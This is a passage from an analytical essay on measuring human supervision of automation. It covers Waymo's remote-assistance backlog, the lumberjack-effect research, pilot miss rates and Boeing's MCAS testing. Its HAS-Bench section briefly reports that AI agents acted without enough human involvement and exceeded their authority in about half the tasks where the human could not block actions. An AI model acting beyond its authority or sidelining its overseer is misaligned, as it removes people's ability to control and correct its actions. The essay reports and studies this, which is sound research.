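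Waymo (2026) gave a fuller account in a filing to California's utilities regulator. Some signals were out by noon, but its vehicles had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 pm, requests rose far above their usual volume and replies slowed. Some vehicles waited at intersections for an answer and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm.

The filing doesn't give the number of requests, the number of staff on duty or the reply times, so readers can't calculate how many vehicles each person could have handled. But an invented example shows how quickly a backlog can build. Suppose staff can answer 20 requests a minute and usually receive 16. If requests rise to 24 a minute, the backlog grows by four a minute. After 55 minutes, 220 vehicles are waiting and a new request takes 11 minutes to reach the front of the queue. The weekly average would still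 be about 16 requests a minute.

The 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that Waymo logged that day are an imperfect measure of this backlog. Waymo says some had other causes, such as ordinary traffic. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) attributes the stops to more than 1,500 robotaxis, but only 829 Waymo vehicles operated in the affected area that afternoon and evening, so many must have stopped more than once. In more than 96% of the stops, the vehicle resumed driving by itself. That is reassuring about the vehicles, but it doesn't show how long they had blocked the road. Waymo declined to disclose this at a city hearing in March 2026, according to San Francisco's county transportation authority (SFCTA), which also reports that Waymo vehicles delayed one ambulance for 40 minutes.

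Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the problem appeared to be an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. Waymo's account mostly supports this, although the software also contributed, because its confirmation requests created the extra work. At the hearing, Waymo's director of product management said the company analyses demand for remote assistance and can increase staffing to match. Myrna Melgar, who chaired the hearing, later told KQED that Waymo's support was "adequate for the day-to-day" but not for a disaster.

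Waymo's changes since then mostly reduce the number of requests. The company can now mark an area as having a power cut, which gives every vehicle there more context and less need to request confirmation. Because the requests share a cause, this one action helps hundreds of vehicles. An alert also warns staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase, which makes request volume a leading indicator.

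These changes are specific to power cuts. On 4 July 2026, more than 30 Waymo vehicles became stuck in the only parking area for San Francisco's fireworks show, KQED reported. Vehicles can also trap one another. After the power cut, Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, pointed out that staff may have to free particular vehicles before others can move. Remote assistance and fan-out formulas that treat each vehicle as independent may handle this poorly.

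Accuracy matters as well as speed when remote staff reply to a vehicle. Senator Markey's office cites a federal investigation which found that a Waymo vehicle illegally passed a school bus after relying on incorrect information from remote staff. If interaction time were the only measure, a quick wrong answer would score better than a slow correct one. Crandall and Cummings make a similar point and suggest also measuring how well a robot performs during and after an interaction.

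### What intervention rates show about AI agents

People who assign work to several AI agents also have to divide their attention, and a natural measure of the load is how often they have to step in. *HAS-Bench* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) calculates a human intervention rate, the share of all steps in a task that the human takes. If the agent takes 16 steps and the human takes 4, the rate is 20%.

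The benchmark has 397 tasks, including customer service, coding, research proposals and bargaining. An AI model plays the human, who can answer the agent's questions, correct its drafts, and approve or block its actions. The agents ran on five models from 2024 and 2025, which are well behind today's best. These are the results for the 30 research tasks when human and agent worked as equal partners.

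| Model | Human share of steps | Tasks with an output | Tasks completed successfully |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 10.9% | 86.7% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 16.9% | 70.0% | 20.0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 18.7% | 96.7% | 40.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 19.9% | 96.7% | 66.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37.3% | 80.0% | 0% |

Claude Sonnet 4 had the lowest intervention rate and Llama had the highest, but neither ever succeeded. Claude Sonnet 4 usually delivered a proposal, but it committed to its own version without involving the human enough. Llama apparently failed because it couldn't use the help. A manager judging by intervention rate alone would have picked Claude Sonnet 4 as the most independent agent.

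The rate can also stay almost constant while results change greatly. Wu and colleagues varied the simulated human's manner while keeping the tasks and the agent the same. In bargaining, the success rate differed by 63 percentage points between the best and worst manner, but the human share of steps differed by only about 4. The count may also be unreliable, since the paper also reports 7% for GPT-4.1 on research tasks in what appears to be the same setting.

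Part of the problem is that the rate counts every human step equally, even though one well-timed refusal can matter more than a dozen comments. On 35 tasks where the agent needed permission for a sensitive action, it never acted without approval when the human could only approve or block actions. When the human could only answer questions or only comment on drafts, the agent stayed within its authority about half the time.

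More human involvement can also cause failures. In coding and research tasks, when the simulated human volunteered information instead of waiting for the agent to ask, 27 tasks that had failed succeeded, but 13 that had succeeded failed. Wu and colleagues attribute the new failures to interventions that came too early or distracted the agent.

For this reason the benchmark also includes measures of quality, which rate whether the agent's questions were necessary, whether it used the feedback it received, and whether its requests for permission were justified. The last measure would also be useful for robotaxis, because each needless request takes the operator's time away from a vehicle that needs help. A separate measure checks every action for safety, since an agent can do something dangerous along the way and still finish in a safe state.

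With real operators, a low intervention rate is even harder to interpret. One person may read everything an agent does and find nothing to correct, while another may have stopped reading. Neither intervenes, so both have a rate of zero. HAS-Bench doesn't capture this difference because its simulated humans don't get bored or distracted. To distinguish the two, evaluators need to know when an intervention was necessary and how often the operator made it. Suppose two operators each supervise 200 tasks, 10 of which need correcting. If one makes 9 of those corrections and the other makes 1, their intervention rates are 4.5% and 0.5%, and the second operator's agents appear more capable.

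The same mistake can inflate fan-out. Neglect time should end when a machine's performance becomes unacceptable, but requests for help and operator interventions are easier to record. If those events are used instead, a machine that never asks for help and whose operator never checks on it would have an unlimited neglect time, and the formula would put no limit on how many such machines one person could supervise.

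## Why good routine performance can hide poor performance in failures

A higher degree of automation tends to help in routine work, so tests in normal conditions usually favour it, even if it leaves operators less able to handle failures. Whether the extra automation is worth having depends on how often it fails, how well people recover and how much harm the remaining errors do.

### An example with 10,000 operations

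Suppose a plant is choosing between two control systems, A and B. System B does more of the operator's work. The automation in each system fails 10 times in 10,000 operations. All the figures are invented.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate in routine operations | 0.1% | 0.05% |
| Error rate when the automation fails | 5% | 30% |
| Expected errors in 9,990 routine operations | 10.0 | 5.0 |
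| Expected errors in 10 failures | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| All expected errors | 10.5 | 8.0 |
| Total if errors during failures count ten times | 15.0 | 35.0 |

B has fewer errors in total. But errors during a failure often do more damage, because the automation is no longer there to limit their effects. If each one does ten times as much damage as a routine error, B's errors do more than twice as much damage in total as A's. A becomes the better choice once an error during a failure does about twice as much damage as a routine one. The choice also depends on the failure rate. With 20 failures instead of 10, the two systems would have almost the same number of errors, and A would be better if errors during failures were even slightly more damaging than routine ones.

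A test of 200 routine operations would reveal none of this. The expected number of errors is 0.2 for A and 0.1 for B, and there is a 74% chance that neither system produces any. If the error counts did differ, B would probably have fewer.

A longer routine test would require many operations and still not measure how well operators handle failures. By the statistical standards used earlier for robotaxis, showing that B makes fewer routine errors would take about 37,000 routine operations per system. Showing that B does worse in failures would take only about 25 to 30 failures per system, because 5% and 30% are so far apart. Each failure should ideally involve a different operator, since people who have just seen the automation fail will watch for another failure.

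### What 18 experiments found

In *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, Christopher Wickens (2021) calls this trade-off the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder. Linda Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues looked for it in a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation on the same task.

The experiments measured different things, from the time taken to identify a fault to the accuracy of military decisions, and few reported effect sizes in a form that could be averaged. The researchers therefore ranked the systems within each experiment, first by degree of automation and then by results, treating two results as tied unless they differed significantly. They then calculated Kendall's tau, which measures how well two rankings agree.

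To calculate tau, take every possible pair of systems. A pair agrees if the more automated system also ranks higher on the result, and disagrees if it ranks lower. Without ties,

tau = (agreeing pairs − disagreeing pairs) / all pairs

Tau is therefore 1 if the rankings match perfectly, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and 0 if there is no overall trend. If some results are tied, the denominator becomes √(number of pairs × number of pairs with different results).

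One of the 18 experiments shows how this works. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, had 56 engineering students supervise a simulated life-support system in a space capsule. Some handled faults by hand, and the rest used one of three aids:

- an aid that diagnosed the fault
- an aid that also listed the actions needed to fix it
- an aid that also carried out those actions once the student had confirmed them

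All three aids improved performance while they were functioning. When the students had to return to manual control, only those who had used the most automated aid had problems. In two of the three pairs of aids, the more automated aid was therefore followed by worse manual performance, and the third pair is tied. This gives tau = −2 / √(3 × 2) = −0.82, the value the meta-analysis reports for the experiment.

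The meta-analysis then took the plain average of tau across experiments.

| Measure | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | 0.509 |
| Performance after failure | 9 | −0.337 |
| Workload ratings | 12 | −0.242 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.294 |

If there were no ties, a tau of 0.509 would mean that the more automated system did better in about 75% of pairs. The figure would be 33% for performance after a failure, meaning a complete breakdown after which people had to do the task by hand.

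The benefit in routine work is well supported, but the evidence on failures is weaker. Only nine experiments, half of the total, measured performance after a failure. Five found that it got worse with more automation, three found essentially no trend, and one found the opposite. The researchers used a lenient threshold for significance, a one-tailed test at the 10% level. The result for failures has a one-tailed p-value of 0.031, so an ordinary two-tailed test would give about 0.06. Leaving out the experiment with the strongest effect would weaken the average effect from −0.337 to −0.25 and raise the one-tailed p-value to about 0.07.

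The workload result is not significant even at the 10% level. The paper reports a p-value of 0.056, but its test statistic (t = −1.284 from 12 experiments) corresponds to about 0.11. With more automation, workload rose strongly in two of those experiments and fell strongly in six.

Because tau uses only ranks, a delay of two seconds and a wrecked plant can produce the same value, so the meta-analysis can't supply error rates like the 5% and 30% in the example. Tau also misses effects that don't rise steadily with the degree of automation. In Endsley and Kaber's 1999 experiment, people recovered less well when the automation had been carrying out the task for them, but the experiment's tau for failures is 0.025. Treating every non-significant difference as a tie also tends to pull the results of small experiments towards zero, so the true trend could be stronger than the average tau.

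### Where the cost begins

Onnasch and her colleagues suspected that most of the harm comes when automation goes from analysing information to selecting actions. In the six experiments that compared systems on either side of this boundary, the average tau was 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after failure.

The proposed explanation is that people remember and understand a situation better when they choose the actions themselves. An operator given a diagnosis still has to decide what to do, while one given a recommendation can accept it without thinking much about the state of the plant. The advice is to keep operators involved in choosing actions wherever recovery from failure matters.

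The figure of −0.90 is weaker evidence than it looks, because only two of the six experiments measured performance after a complete breakdown. Both came from the same Berlin laboratory. One was the life-support experiment, whose results don't fit the proposed boundary very well, because the aid that recommended actions caused no more problems than the one that only gave a diagnosis. The problems appeared when the aid also carried out the actions.

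Other evidence for the boundary comes from cases where the automation kept working but gave bad advice. Manzey and colleagues describe a 2001 experiment by Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder on ice forming on an aircraft in flight. Ice on the wings and ice on the tail require different responses. One aid identified where the ice was, and the other also recommended what to do. Both improved pilots' decisions when they were right. When they were wrong, pilots did worse than with no aid, and the aid that recommended actions did more harm.

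Wickens describes an experiment with a simulated robotic arm of the kind astronauts use. People moved the arm by hand, by following a guidance line on the screen, or by letting an autopilot follow the line. The automation worked perfectly during practice and the first six trials. In the seventh, incorrect coordinates led the arm towards a table, and the warning for nearby hazards also failed. People using the autopilot had performed best in the routine trials but performed worst in the failure. The guidance line had also helped in routine trials, and it did little harm when it was wrong.

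This result supports a trade-off, but the autopilot both chose the movements and carried them out, so the experiment cannot show which of the two caused the harm. The boundary between giving a diagnosis and recommending actions is probably most useful for deciding which designs to test more carefully. If a new version recommends actions where the old one only gave a diagnosis, a good routine score does not justify skipping tests with failures.

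### Does the trade-off hold for professionals?

Most participants in these experiments were students doing simplified tasks after a few hours of training. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning point out that only 4 of the 18 experiments used other participants, and that the military personnel in one of those 4 were working outside their expertise. The four experiments show no consistent pattern. Only one of them, which used air traffic controllers, measured performance after a failure, and its tau was 0.

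*Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, a 2018 presentation by Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, describes their reanalysis of several nuclear control room simulator studies. In one study, automating the operating procedures made routine performance more efficient (p < 0.014) but did not significantly affect failure performance, workload or situation awareness. However, the study could easily have missed a substantial negative effect on any of these. The statistics imply that it had only about six participants. Most were engineers rather than licensed operators, and they were free not to use the automated procedures.

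Their main evidence comes from a better experiment, reported in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020). Eight licensed crews worked in a full-scale simulator with four degrees of automation, from manual procedures to a computer system that carried out much of the work. In each scenario, the crew tested the plant's pressure relief system, and one valve stuck open. The automated procedure could not continue, and the crew was supposed to close a second valve to block the leak. The simulator then introduced another disturbance and later a reactor shutdown, both of which made the stuck valve matter again.

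Jamieson and Skraaning found that situation awareness increased with automation, whereas the lumberjack effect predicts that it decreases. They found that automation had no significant effect on workload or on how well crews handled the failure. They concluded that designers should be cautious about applying the lumberjack effect to complex work.

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, made five objections. One is that the valve broke but the system that automated the procedures did not, and a working system for handling faults might well help a crew deal with a broken valve. This is a strong objection to treating the experiment as a replication of the meta-analysis, which looked at failures of the automation itself. Balfe et al., in *Impact of Automation*, found something similar in railway signalling, where more automation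 lowered workload both in normal running and during disruption, which again was not a loss of the automation.

The objection is weaker as a reason to ignore the result. Crews in real plants have to deal with stuck valves, and when a procedure system stops because of one, they have to solve the problem themselves. The experiment is fairly good evidence about off-nominal events of that kind, but poor evidence about a procedure system that gives wrong instructions or goes blank.

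Wickens and colleagues also criticised the measure of situation awareness. After each scenario, operators rated how important various plant measurements had been, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of experts. An operator can know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open. By the time they gave the ratings, the crew might also have worked out what had happened. These problems make the reported rise in awareness hard to interpret. But the meta-analysis also used loose criteria for awareness, accepting questionnaires and even some errors as evidence that operators had lost it.

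The objection that eight crews are too few is stronger against a null result than against a positive one. Jamieson and Skraaning stood by their conclusions in a reply, *The Harder They Fall?* (2020). They added data from two more scenarios, and the effects on response time and task performance were still far from significant (p = 0.78 and 0.70). They put the power of this larger analysis at 94%. This answers the objection well if the effect is large, but it can't exclude a small one. It also doesn't account for surprise. Each crew met a stuck valve in all four scenarios, so most of the data come from crews who had already seen one, and the first failure tends to be the hardest to handle.

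The operators, however, reported more trouble staying involved in the work as automation increased, and Wickens and colleagues think these reports deserved more weight. Jamieson and Skraaning responded that the operators may have just disliked unfamiliar technology. Ratings of control and awareness are often a poor guide to behaviour, so the objective results should count for more here, but the ratings are still a reason to repeat the experiment with a rarer and more surprising failure.

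Finally, as Wickens and colleagues rightly note, the experiment did not measure routine performance, so it could not test whether better routine work comes with worse performance in failures. This doesn't affect the narrower finding that more automation did not measurably worsen the crews' handling of the valve.

In simple laboratory tasks, more automation tends to make it harder for people to recover when the automation fails. For trained crews, there are too few studies to say whether the effect is absent, smaller or just harder to detect. There are also too few studies of chatbots and similar tools, whose users mostly have no training as operators. Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin (2026), in *GenAI as complete cognitive automation for untrained users at population scale*, argue that these tools fall outside the conditions in which researchers established the effects of automation, and that we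 don't yet know whether those effects persist, grow or change. Anyone choosing between two designs should measure how the intended users perform when each one fails, instead of inferring it from the degree of automation.

### What counts as an automation failure

The argument about the stuck valve led to a broader one about what counts as an automation failure. In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), Skraaning and Jamieson argue that researchers often define the term too narrowly or too broadly to test predictions about how people respond. Narrow definitions cover only the loss of an automated function, while broad ones include anything the automation does that the operator did not expect.

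The narrow definition leaves out cases like the Schiphol crash, in which the autothrottle was working as designed. An experiment that switched the autothrottle off would have tested whether the crew could control engine power by hand, but not whether they could work out why an autothrottle that appeared to be working was keeping the engines at idle.

Skraaning and Jamieson sort failures of automation into three kinds. A component or program may break down, as when a controller loses power. Connected parts may produce a bad result together, as when a working controller acts on a false sensor reading. Or the design may mislead the operator, as when the automation switches to a mode that is hard to see. They treat slips by operators and organisations, such as turning the automation off by accident, as a separate category.

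In one of the fifteen commentaries that followed, *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems*, Cooke wants to study failures within a whole system of several people and machines. This is a sensible way to investigate an accident, since causes such as staffing and training are otherwise easy to miss. It is less useful for defining a measure, because if every bad outcome involving automation counts as an automation failure, two studies can both report "failure performance" but measure almost entirely different things.

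Another criticism was that nobody had shown that people cope differently with the different kinds of failure. This is fair, and Skraaning and Jamieson accept that the experiments still need to be done. But researchers have had little chance to find out, because their experiments have mostly used a few simple kinds of failure. One commentary classified the failures in dozens of driving experiments and found only two experiments in which connected parts had together produced a bad result.

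For now, a failure score should come with a description of what failed, whether an alarm sounded and what the operator could see. Failures where the system goes blank may need a separate score from failures where it keeps running on false data. In the example with systems A and B, the 30% error rate might be an average of 10% for obvious breakdowns and 50% for silent ones. The average would then underestimate the error rate at a plant where most failures are silent.

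### Improving recovery without giving up the benefits

One way to improve recovery is to automate less, but this gives up some of the routine benefit. Another is to show operators more clearly what the automation is doing and what information it is using. Wickens describes research on this by Fitri Trapsilawati and colleagues, in which 48 people with air traffic control experience used an aid that recommended how to keep aircraft apart. The aid gave good advice for several sessions, then recommended a manoeuvre that would have put an aircraft in conflict with another.

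Controllers did much worse on this first failure than when the aid was right, but the drop was much smaller for the half who also had a side view of the airspace showing the aircraft's altitudes. The side view improved routine performance only a little, so a purchaser who looked only at routine results could reasonably have decided it was not worth the money. The study didn't include a failure of a less automated aid, so it can't show whether a good display removes the trade-off altogether.

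In adaptive automation, control moves back and forth between the operator and the machine, for example when the operator is overloaded or an emergency starts. Johnson (2025), in *Teaming With Technology*, pooled 35 studies that compared adaptive automation with manual control or a fixed degree of automation. Adaptive automation improved task performance by about 0.35 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.60) and safety-related outcomes by about 0.30 (0.05 to 0.55). It lowered workload by about 0.50 (0.25 to 0.75).

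These results are encouraging, but the safety category combines recovery from failures with situation awareness and the detection of critical events, so an improvement in one could hide a lack of improvement in another. Some of the comparisons are with manual control, where there is no automation to fail. The figures also seem rough, since all three confidence intervals are exactly the same width even though the outcomes come from different sets of studies. Johnson's analysis is a reason to try adaptive automation, but not evidence that failures are as easy to handle with it as with less automation.

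### Skills that fade

A short test can overestimate how well operators handle failures, even if the failures are realistic. Participants have often learned to do the task by hand only a few hours before the automation fails, while an operator at work may not have done it by hand for two years. If system B's error rate in failures is 30% when the system is new, the rate could be higher once operators have lost practice, and a one-day test would not reveal the change.

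Research on adaptive automation has largely ignored skill loss. None of Johnson's 35 studies measured whether people kept their skills over the long term, and only two tested manual performance after a period of automation. One found no difference from people who had used fixed automation, and the other suggested a slight decline.

A 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues provides more direct evidence from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Four Polish centres had introduced an AI system that highlights possible growths on the screen, and doctors used it in only some examinations. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. They measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can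 turn into cancer.

Before AI was introduced, doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%). Afterwards, they found adenomas in 145 of 648 examinations done without AI (22.4%). The difference was 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and it remained after the researchers adjusted for factors including patients' age and sex.

The drop is large enough to matter, but the study can't establish that AI caused it. It had no comparison group of centres that never adopted AI, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been busier. Doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, also below the original 28.4%. The rate should have risen if the AI helped and nothing else changed. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have been searching less carefully both with and without AI.

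Three months is also a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill. They may instead have got used to the AI pointing out growths, and looked less actively when it was off. That habit might disappear after a few days without AI, while doctors who had lost the skill would need retraining. Researchers could tell which had happened by having doctors work without AI for several weeks and checking how quickly their detection rate recovered.

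To detect either problem, an employer needs to measure operators' unaided performance before introducing the automation and at intervals afterwards. The cases should be of similar difficulty each time, and a comparison group that does not use the automation would help separate its effects from other changes. These tests take time and temporarily give up the automation's benefits. In medicine they may also put patients at risk, so recorded cases or simulators are often a better choice. Scores from work with the automation on cannot replace these tests, because a good machine can keep the scores steady while the operator's own ability declines.

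## How quickly operators notice and respond to a failure

Response time is the time from the start of a failure until the operator notices that something is wrong, works out what it is and takes corrective action. Wickens, Hooey and colleagues (2009), in *Predicting Pilot Performance in Off-Nominal Conditions*, divide pilots' responses into the same three steps and point out that the first may never happen. People often fail to notice unexpected events, even fairly conspicuous ones.

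Timing each step separately helps designers decide what to improve. Suppose a cooling pump stops and the operator starts the backup pump 40 seconds later. An eye tracker shows that the operator first looked at the flow reading after 25 seconds, and a log shows that they opened the right procedure after 35. Noticing took about 25 seconds, diagnosing 10 and acting 5. A better alarm could save up to 25 seconds, while a shorter procedure would save very little. The split is approximate, because an operator can look at a reading without realising that it is wrong.

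Evaluators also have to decide when to start and stop timing. If they start when an alarm sounds, they leave out any time the failure went undetected before the alarm. If they stop at the operator's first action, a quick but wrong action counts as a fast response.

### Why the average can mislead

People respond more slowly to rarer events. The usual formula for this, the Hick–Hyman law, is

response time = a + b × log₂(1/p)

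where p is the probability of the event and a and b depend on the person and the task. If b is 0.15 seconds, an event that occurs once in 10,000 trials takes about 1.5 seconds longer to respond to than one that occurs once in 10. That delay matters in a car, but much less in a control room. A failure that the operator never notices is dangerous in both, and it has no response time to include in an average.

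In an invented example, 20 operators face the same failure, and six of them never notice it. The designers then add a second alarm that sounds after 10 seconds and repeat the test with 20 new operators.

| | One alarm | Two alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Responded after 4 seconds | 14 | 14 |
| Responded after 12 seconds | 0 | 4 |
| Never responded | 6 | 2 |
| Average of those who responded | 4.0 seconds | 5.8 seconds |
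| Miss rate | 30% | 10% |
| Time by which 90% had responded | Never | 12 seconds |

The second alarm cut the miss rate by two-thirds but increased the average response time, because it turned four misses into slow responses and the average excludes misses. The average can therefore be shorter when the slowest operators miss the failure altogether.

If each miss is counted as the full length of the trial, the average depends on how long the trial lasts. With one alarm, it would be 11.8 seconds in a 30-second trial and 20.8 seconds in a 60-second trial. It is better to report the miss rate and a high percentile of response time, such as the time by which 90% of all operators had responded. If the failure has a known deadline, the most useful figure is the share of operators who respond correctly before it. With a 10-second deadline, the second alarm would not help, because the four extra responses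 would come too late.

### Events that pilots miss

Wickens, Hooey and colleagues collected 35 flight simulator studies of off-nominal events, such as an engine failure or another aircraft on the runway. Few of the studies reported response times, so the researchers analyzed miss rates. They called an event truly surprising if, for example, it happened on the last landing after a series without failures, and merely unexpected if the pilot had already met a different failure in the experiment.

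Pilots missed 50% of truly surprising events outside the aircraft and 23% of merely unexpected ones. The other two comparisons were about where the event appeared and whether the pilot was using a "highway in the sky", a cockpit display that draws the planned route as a path to follow. *Identifying Black Swans in NextGen* (Wickens, Hooey and colleagues, 2009), a longer journal version, used 25 studies and got somewhat different results.

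| Comparison | Conference paper | Journal article |
|---|---|---|
| Outside events: truly surprising or merely unexpected | 50% or 23% missed | 50% or 23% missed |
| Truly surprising outside events: with or without the highway display | 55% or 26% missed | 55% or 33% missed |
| Outside the aircraft or on the instruments | 55% or 19% missed | 29% or 39% missed |

The highway display seems to hold pilots' attention inside the cockpit, so they miss more of what happens outside. The conference and journal versions are fairly consistent on this, but not on the effect of an event's location. The conference paper reports that pilots missed more events outside, but its conclusion describes an advantage for events in the forward view. The journal article reports such an advantage overall, but not for truly surprising events. Neither figure is a reliable basis for deciding where to put a warning.

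The effect of surprise is the same in both versions, but it is probably smaller than it looks, because studies of truly surprising events used the highway display more often, which would raise their miss rate. In the journal article, Wickens and colleagues found no effect of surprise for events on the instruments, with 41% missed in both groups. They had not expected this and suspect that other differences between the studies hid an effect. Such differences could distort any of the comparisons, because they combined events from separate studies instead of assigning pilots to one condition or the other.

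Pilots in the journal analysis missed 32% of events on average, in reasonably realistic simulators. The researchers had planned to use accident reports too, but could not get a comparable figure from them. In nearly all the relevant accidents the pilots eventually noticed the problem, and the flight recordings seldom showed when they noticed it.

### Predicting misses from where pilots look

Simulator studies are expensive, and no pilot has experience with a cockpit that hasn't been built yet. Wickens and colleagues therefore used a computer model called N-SEEV to predict miss rates. The model moves a simulated eye around the cockpit and the view outside. The eye goes more often to places that stand out, change often or matter for the task, and less often to places that take more effort to reach.

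The researchers then introduce an event and record how long the simulated eye, which looks at two places a second, takes to land on it. If the eye hasn't reached the event within 7.5 seconds, the event counts as a miss. They repeat this 1,000 times to get a predicted miss rate. They set the pilot's expectation of seeing anything there to 0 for a truly surprising event and to 0.2 for a merely unexpected one.

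The researchers compared the model's predictions with the observed miss rates for both sides of each of the three comparisons, which gave six data points. The correlation was 0.72 in the conference paper and 0.73 in the journal article. This is weak evidence that the model works, because with six points a correlation of 0.72 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.2 to 0.97. The researchers had also picked comparisons with large effects, and they kept the 7.5-second limit partly because it gave the best correlation with these data.

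All six of the model's predictions were within 15 percentage points of the observed rates, and four were within 7. The model did worst on surprise, predicting a difference of about 10 points between truly surprising and merely unexpected events when the observed difference was 27. Part of the gap may come from the highway displays. Wickens and colleagues also suggest that a first failure may differ in kind from later ones, in which case lowering a single setting in the model would not reproduce it.

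They also predicted miss rates for proposed cockpits, including one in which pilots would use a traffic display to keep their own distance from other aircraft. The conference paper predicts that a lone pilot in that cockpit would miss 62% of surprising outside events, and the journal article predicts 52%. Both predict 83% if the pilot is also dealing with an engine failure. These figures are too uncertain to use in a safety case, but they are a good reason to test that combination in a simulator before approving it.

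### One surprise per person

Once participants have seen one failure, they start to expect another, so an experimenter can surprise each of them only once. Suppose 12 pilots each face four failures, and miss 50% of the first ones and 23% of the rest. The overall miss rate across the 48 trials is 30%, but only 12 of those trials measured how pilots respond to a surprise failure.

Testing 12 pilots gives only a rough estimate of how often pilots miss a failure. Even if all 12 notice the first failure, the 95% upper limit on the miss rate is 22%, by the same reasoning as for a fleet with no fatal crashes. With no misses, it would take 59 pilots to bring the limit below 5%. Comparing two cockpits also takes many pilots, because each cockpit needs its own group. Detecting a difference as large as 50% versus 23% takes about 36 pilots per group, by the statistical standards used earlier for robotaxis.

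Experimenters can learn more from each group of operators by varying which failure comes first, so that each kind of failure surprises some of them. Later failures are still useful for testing whether operators know what to do once they have noticed a problem, as long as experimenters keep those results separate from the results for the first failure.

A failure can also be unexpected because of its form, as Steve Casner's 2013 experiment with Boeing 747 pilots showed. Each pilot faced the same three kinds of event in both practised and unfamiliar forms. The pilots responded similarly to the practised forms, but their responses to the unfamiliar ones varied widely. That variation is another reason not to rely on an average, since the pilots who did worst matter most for safety.

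Geven explains in *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* that ordinary drills don't give pilots practice at recognising the many forms an emergency can take. When pilots know which failure is coming, a drill measures how well they act but barely measures how well they notice or diagnose the failure. Recognition seems to be trainable. Landman found in 2018 that pilots who had trained with unpredictable and varied scenarios coped better with an unexpected situation than pilots whose training was predictable. The two groups did not differ significantly in the control tests, so those tests alone would not have shown the benefit.

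### What Boeing tested on the 737 MAX

Boeing tested how pilots responded to a failure that later contributed to two crashes, but in an unusually simple form. The 737 MAX had a function called MCAS that could push the nose down during manual flight with the wing flaps retracted. It did so by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, when a sensor showed that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle. Pilots could reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the sensor reading stayed high, MCAS moved the stabiliser again five seconds later.

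The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes how Boeing tested an unwanted activation of MCAS. Engineers moved the stabiliser in a flight simulator at the same rate and for the same time as MCAS would. The pilots could see a wheel beside them turn as the stabiliser moved, feel the control column get heavier and see the nose drop. They were Boeing test pilots, according to Aerospace America.

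Boeing told the NTSB that it was studying the response to an unwanted movement regardless of the cause, so it did not simulate a faulty sensor. The tests therefore left out the other warnings that a faulty sensor would have set off. The control column would have shaken to warn of a stall, and alerts would have shown that the two pilots' airspeed and altitude readings disagreed.

Boeing's assessment also relied on several assumptions about pilots:

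- They would readily recognise an unwanted movement and could counter it with ordinary use of the controls.
- They would not need exceptional skill or strength.
- They would immediately relieve heavy forces on the controls, for example by adjusting the stabiliser.
- They would follow the emergency procedures they had memorised.

On this basis, Boeing rated the hazard as "major", the second lowest of four ratings, below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". A "major" failure might reduce control or increase the crew's workload. The rating determines how strict the requirements are for equipment, procedures and training, so an optimistic assumption about pilots can lead to weaker safeguards that leave pilots with more to do.

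On three flights, a faulty sensor activated MCAS and the control column shook. The alerts about airspeed and altitude also appeared on all three.

| Flight | First automatic nose-down movement | What the crew did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lion Air, the flight before the crash | 10 seconds | Reversed several movements, then switched off the stabiliser's motor | Landed safely |
| Lion Air 610, October 2018 | 10 seconds | Reversed more than 20 movements over about six minutes, but not all of the last few completely | Crashed, killing 189 people |
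| Ethiopian Airlines 302, March 2019 | 9 seconds | Partly reversed the first movement, reversed the second, then switched off the motor, which later seems to have come back on | Crashed, killing 157 people |

Response times for these flights depend heavily on which action counts as the response. The crew of Lion Air 610 moved the stabiliser back soon after its first movement ended, and did so repeatedly after that. They never switched off the motor, which was the emergency procedure Boeing was counting on, so they have no response time if that is the action measured. Boeing had expected pilots to recognise a continuous movement as a runaway stabiliser, but on these flights the movement came in bursts, among several other warnings.

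The Ethiopian captain began to reverse the first movement about 3 seconds after it ended, or 12 seconds after it began. The crew later switched off the motor, which was the right action but came too late to make the aircraft easy to control. It was still out of balance, and they had to keep pulling on the control column to hold it level. The time taken to reach the right switch would therefore not have been a sufficient measure either.

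The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous alerts could affect pilots' responses. It based this on preliminary accident reports and acknowledged that training, design and previous experience also affect how pilots respond. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel of aviation regulators, also reported in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) that nobody had marked MCAS as needing extra human factors scrutiny, so nobody designed human factors tests for it.

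A more realistic test would have included the sensor failure and all its consequences, without telling the pilots what to expect. Even if it did not reproduce the accidents, it would have shown whether crews could pick out the stabiliser's movement from everything else happening, which Boeing's tests made easy.

### How four seconds became an assumption

Boeing based its assumption that pilots would respond quickly partly on guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator. Test pilots who create a malfunction on purpose know what is about to happen and how to correct it, so under the guidance they wait before acting. They allow at least one second for recognising the malfunction and another one to three seconds for reacting, depending on the phase of flight.

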